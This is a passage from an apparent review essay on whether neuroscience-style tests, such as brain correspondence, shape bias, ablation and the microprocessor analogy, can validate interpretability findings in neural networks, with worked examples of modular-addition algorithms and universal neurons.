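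A failed metamer test is weak evidence about any particular feature. The procedure matches a whole layer, so a layer with a good curve detector can fail because of what its other units are insensitive to. Feather and colleagues point out that failure shows only that the network's representations are not enough to explain how people recognise things, and that the brain may still have them. Passing is weak evidence too, since a network that copied its input unchanged would pass.

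The result is more troubling for feature visualization, which optimizes images in a similar way. Researchers often add a term that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. When Feather and colleagues added such a term, people recognized more of the metamers, even though the network was the same. So a visualization may look sensible partly because of the added term.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave the shape of one object the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images and counted how often people and networks answered with the shape:

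shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

ImageNet may encourage this reliance on texture because a network can do well on it without using overall shape. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its first five guesses for 70% of the photographs. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When trained and tested on these images, the patch network scored only 10%. ResNet-50 scored 79% and its shape bias rose to 81%, so its architecture had not prevented it from using shape.

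Later networks have narrowed the gap further. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation. It imitates the way human vision matures by starting training with blurred, low-contrast images in weak colour and gradually improving them. A ResNet-50 trained this way on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% after ordinary training. A milder version of the method gave a shape bias of 70% and slightly higher classification accuracy than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%). When the researchers tested each change separately, contrast had a much larger effect than blur.

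Researchers also dispute what the original test measures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so more of the image supports the texture answer. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples where outlines from the texture image remain visible, so a supposed texture answer could be a response to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

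Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while a ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62% and people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and not on texture.

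The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the two treatments were not equally severe. By the researchers' measures, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture information, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. The 80% and 28% figures therefore don't show whether the network needs shape or texture more. The comparison with people is more reliable because they saw the same altered images, and it confirms that the ordinary ResNet-50 depends more on local detail than people do.

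If a classifier relies heavily on local detail, it ought to contain units that respond to fur, feathers and weave. This reliance differs from human behaviour, but it makes the texture detectors that researchers find inside such a network more plausible.

### Better classifiers and the visual cortex

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also better predicted responses in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reported that the trend had reversed. They compared 135 networks with recordings of how strongly 95 neurons in the face areas of two monkeys responded to each part of an image. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict these responses less well. The best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often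 responded to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces.

The researchers then trained six networks to base their decisions on the parts of photographs that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others did, so the mismatch seems to come more from training than from architecture. But the evidence is narrow because each monkey saw only 14 images.

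Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined larger sets of networks. On Brain-Score, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, and worse beyond that. In another comparison, a network from 2023 that classified better than people predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found a similar decline with a different method. It used the activity of each monkey or network to separate pairs of categories, such as cars and boats, and measured whether the same images were hard for two systems to classify. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys, but only 0.29 on average between networks and monkeys. Across 43 networks, agreement with the monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose (r = −0.70).

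The results of the largest study so far conflict with this. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Accuracy and brain prediction were positively correlated in all 84 brain areas and sensor groups they examined. Among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67.

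Part of the disagreement may come from which networks were tested. Gokce and colleagues deliberately included many networks trained on very little data, which are bad at both tasks, and a cut-off of 40% is far below the 70% at which Linsley and colleagues saw the trend reverse. A positive correlation over the whole range can occur despite a decline at the top. But Gokce and colleagues also tested networks trained on up to 2.2 billion images, and these mostly levelled off. Training networks partly on brain recordings did produce a small trade-off. In one vision transformer, average brain prediction rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

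Beyond a certain point, then, networks that classify better predict the cortex little or no better, and on some measures they predict it worse. This is a problem for the contravariance principle, which predicts that systems solving a harder task should become more alike. Its defenders can reply that labelling photographs from the internet is not the task the visual cortex evolved to solve, so a network that gets better at it need not become more like a brain.

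### The critique by Bowers and colleagues

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly that good predictions on large collections of photographs don't establish why a network predicts well. If most round objects in the collection are also smooth, for instance, a network that detects only smoothness could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to roundness. Psychologists separate such explanations with experiments that change one property at a time, and Bowers and colleagues argued that networks account for very few of the results. One of their examples was the difference between texture and shape.

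The journal published the article with many replies. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues answered that networks are still the best available models that can take any image as input, and that researchers should add the troublesome experiments to a common set of tests. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of current networks does not refute the approach. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre blamed the failures on training data and learning algorithms, which they thought researchers could fix. In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks would be important in future models of vision, but maintained that many claims of a close correspondence between networks and people were unjustified.

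The objection about confounded stimuli is sound, and it applies to interpretability too. But Golan and colleagues' reply has no equivalent there, because a claim that ResNet-50 contains a certain circuit is about that one trained network. The claim is false if the circuit isn't there, whatever other networks do, and it may be true even if ResNet-50 is a poor model of human vision.

### Modular addition

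The lack of a brain counterpart lowers confidence in a finding only if we would expect a real feature to have one. Nobody expects a mouse to do modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition and confirmed their explanation without using animal data.

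Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from zero at 113. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those, and much later began to answer the other pairs correctly. The algorithm it had learned treats numbers as angles. The following example uses 7 instead of 113, so that 5 + 4 = 2.

1. The network places each number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × kn/7, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the number 5 is at 257.1° and the number 4 is at 205.7°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4.
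2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. The results are 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which is exactly where the number 2 lies on the circle.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/7), which is highest when c is correct, and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

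| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more with 113 numbers, because a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

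Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the network's representation of the numbers, and products of them in the activity of most of its middle units. The weights leading to the output also matched the third step. The researchers then used ablation to test whether the network relied on this structure. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and slightly improved when they removed everything else, so the rest of the activity was not helping.

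These tests show more directly than a match with an animal could that the network contains the scheme and uses it. The scheme loosely resembles the grid modules of the entorhinal cortex, which also combine several repeating codes to remove ambiguity, but the ablations would be just as convincing without that resemblance. A match would matter only for the claim that other systems use the same scheme.

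### Many solutions to one task

Other networks add in a different way. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) described a second algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named after the two ways of using the circle. The "clock" is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. The "pizza" also places numbers on a circle, but it begins by averaging the two positions instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The averaged point lies on the line halfway between the two angles, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart they are. After further processing, the score for an answer c is roughly

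|cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/7)

In the small example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. The clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, so it needs other frequencies to make up for weak cases. The pizza's score depends on the difference between the inputs, and Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the two algorithms apart. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while those whose attention weighted all inputs equally tended to learn the pizza. Modest changes in a network's width or attention strength could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks learned neither in a pure form.

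The pizza algorithm shows that the task doesn't require the clock algorithm, but it doesn't cast doubt on the clock that Nanda and colleagues found in their network. The two networks are also alike at a coarser level, since both place numbers on circles. Hu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, where a circuit's overall algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change.

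Even networks that differ only in their random starting weights have few individual neurons in common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that shared an architecture and training data. They ran 100 million words and word fragments through each copy and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs. For each neuron in one copy, they calculated

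excess correlation = average best match − average best match after rotation

The first term is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, averaged over the four other copies. The second term repeats the search after randomly mixing the activity of the neurons in each layer, to measure how good a match the search would find if individual neurons had no special role. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 before mixing and 0.2 after would score 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5.

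Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (a little over 1%) passed. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, others to the word after a comma or to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050. Most universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing.

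The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and features that are directions rather than single neurons may recur more often. Still, if about 99% of a network's neurons have no close counterpart in a retrained copy, then a neuron's lack of a counterpart in a brain is very weak evidence that its description is wrong. Recurrence is more useful for choosing what to study, because the neurons that recur tend to be the ones researchers can understand.

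Biological circuits can also produce the same activity in many different ways. The pyloric circuit in the stomach nervous system of lobsters and crabs produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified circuit with three model neurons, varying the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in lobsters, and the same connections were weak in some of these versions and strong in others.

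The simulations could have included settings that no animal uses, but later measurements showed that crabs with similar rhythms differ two- to fourfold in their amounts of particular ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity. An accurate measurement in one crab may therefore not match the same measurement in another, just as Pagan and colleagues' rats differed in how they made the same decision. Biologists respond by looking for what the working circuits have in common, which may be a combination of values instead of any single value. They do not conclude from the mismatch that the first measurement was an artifact.

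### A microprocessor as a test of methods

When a method gives a plausible description of a brain, researchers have no known right answer to check it against. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand completely. The simulation recorded all 3,510 transistors while the processor ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

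They first disabled one transistor at a time. Nearly half the transistors made no difference, about as many stopped all three games from starting, and a smaller number stopped only one game. A neuroscientist might have called one of this last group a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", but transistors implement simple operations such as adding binary digits. A single game fails when it needs an operation that the other two don't. The ablation correctly identified which transistors the games needed, but it didn't show what those transistors did.

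Tuning curves were misleading too. Some transistors responded most at a particular brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them served to represent brightness. Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors produced rhythms like those that electrodes record in brains, but these also did little to explain how the processor worked. Reducing the activity to a few components did reveal some real signals, including the processor's clock. But none of the methods recovered the design that an engineer would describe, with registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions.

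Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain differs from a microprocessor. A chip has little redundancy, so removing one transistor can break it, whereas a brain usually tolerates the loss of one cell. A method could therefore fail on the chip and still work on a brain. But redundancy also causes errors. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing only one side would not have revealed that each side can restore the other.

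When a system's mechanisms are known, researchers can measure how often a method finds a mechanism that is there and how often it reports one that isn't. These two rates determine how much a finding should change someone's mind, and for brains researchers mostly have to guess them. Comparing the method's results with a brain is a less direct test, because a disagreement could mean that the method failed, that the brain works differently, or that the recording missed the relevant cells.

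Sun and Toneva tested a method for detecting shared algorithms on sorting and counting networks they had programmed by hand, so they already knew which pairs it should classify as equivalent. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so the method could not succeed by comparing outputs. Korznikov and colleagues similarly exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders by building activations from directions they had chosen themselves.

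Programmed systems can be too easy a test, though. A network written by hand may keep each step in its own component, while a trained one may spread steps over many components or mix several algorithms, as some of the modular addition networks did. Small trained networks whose algorithms researchers have worked out are a harder test. Researchers could apply a new method to a clock network and a pizza network without labeling which is which, then check the algorithm it identifies in each against the known one and by ablation.
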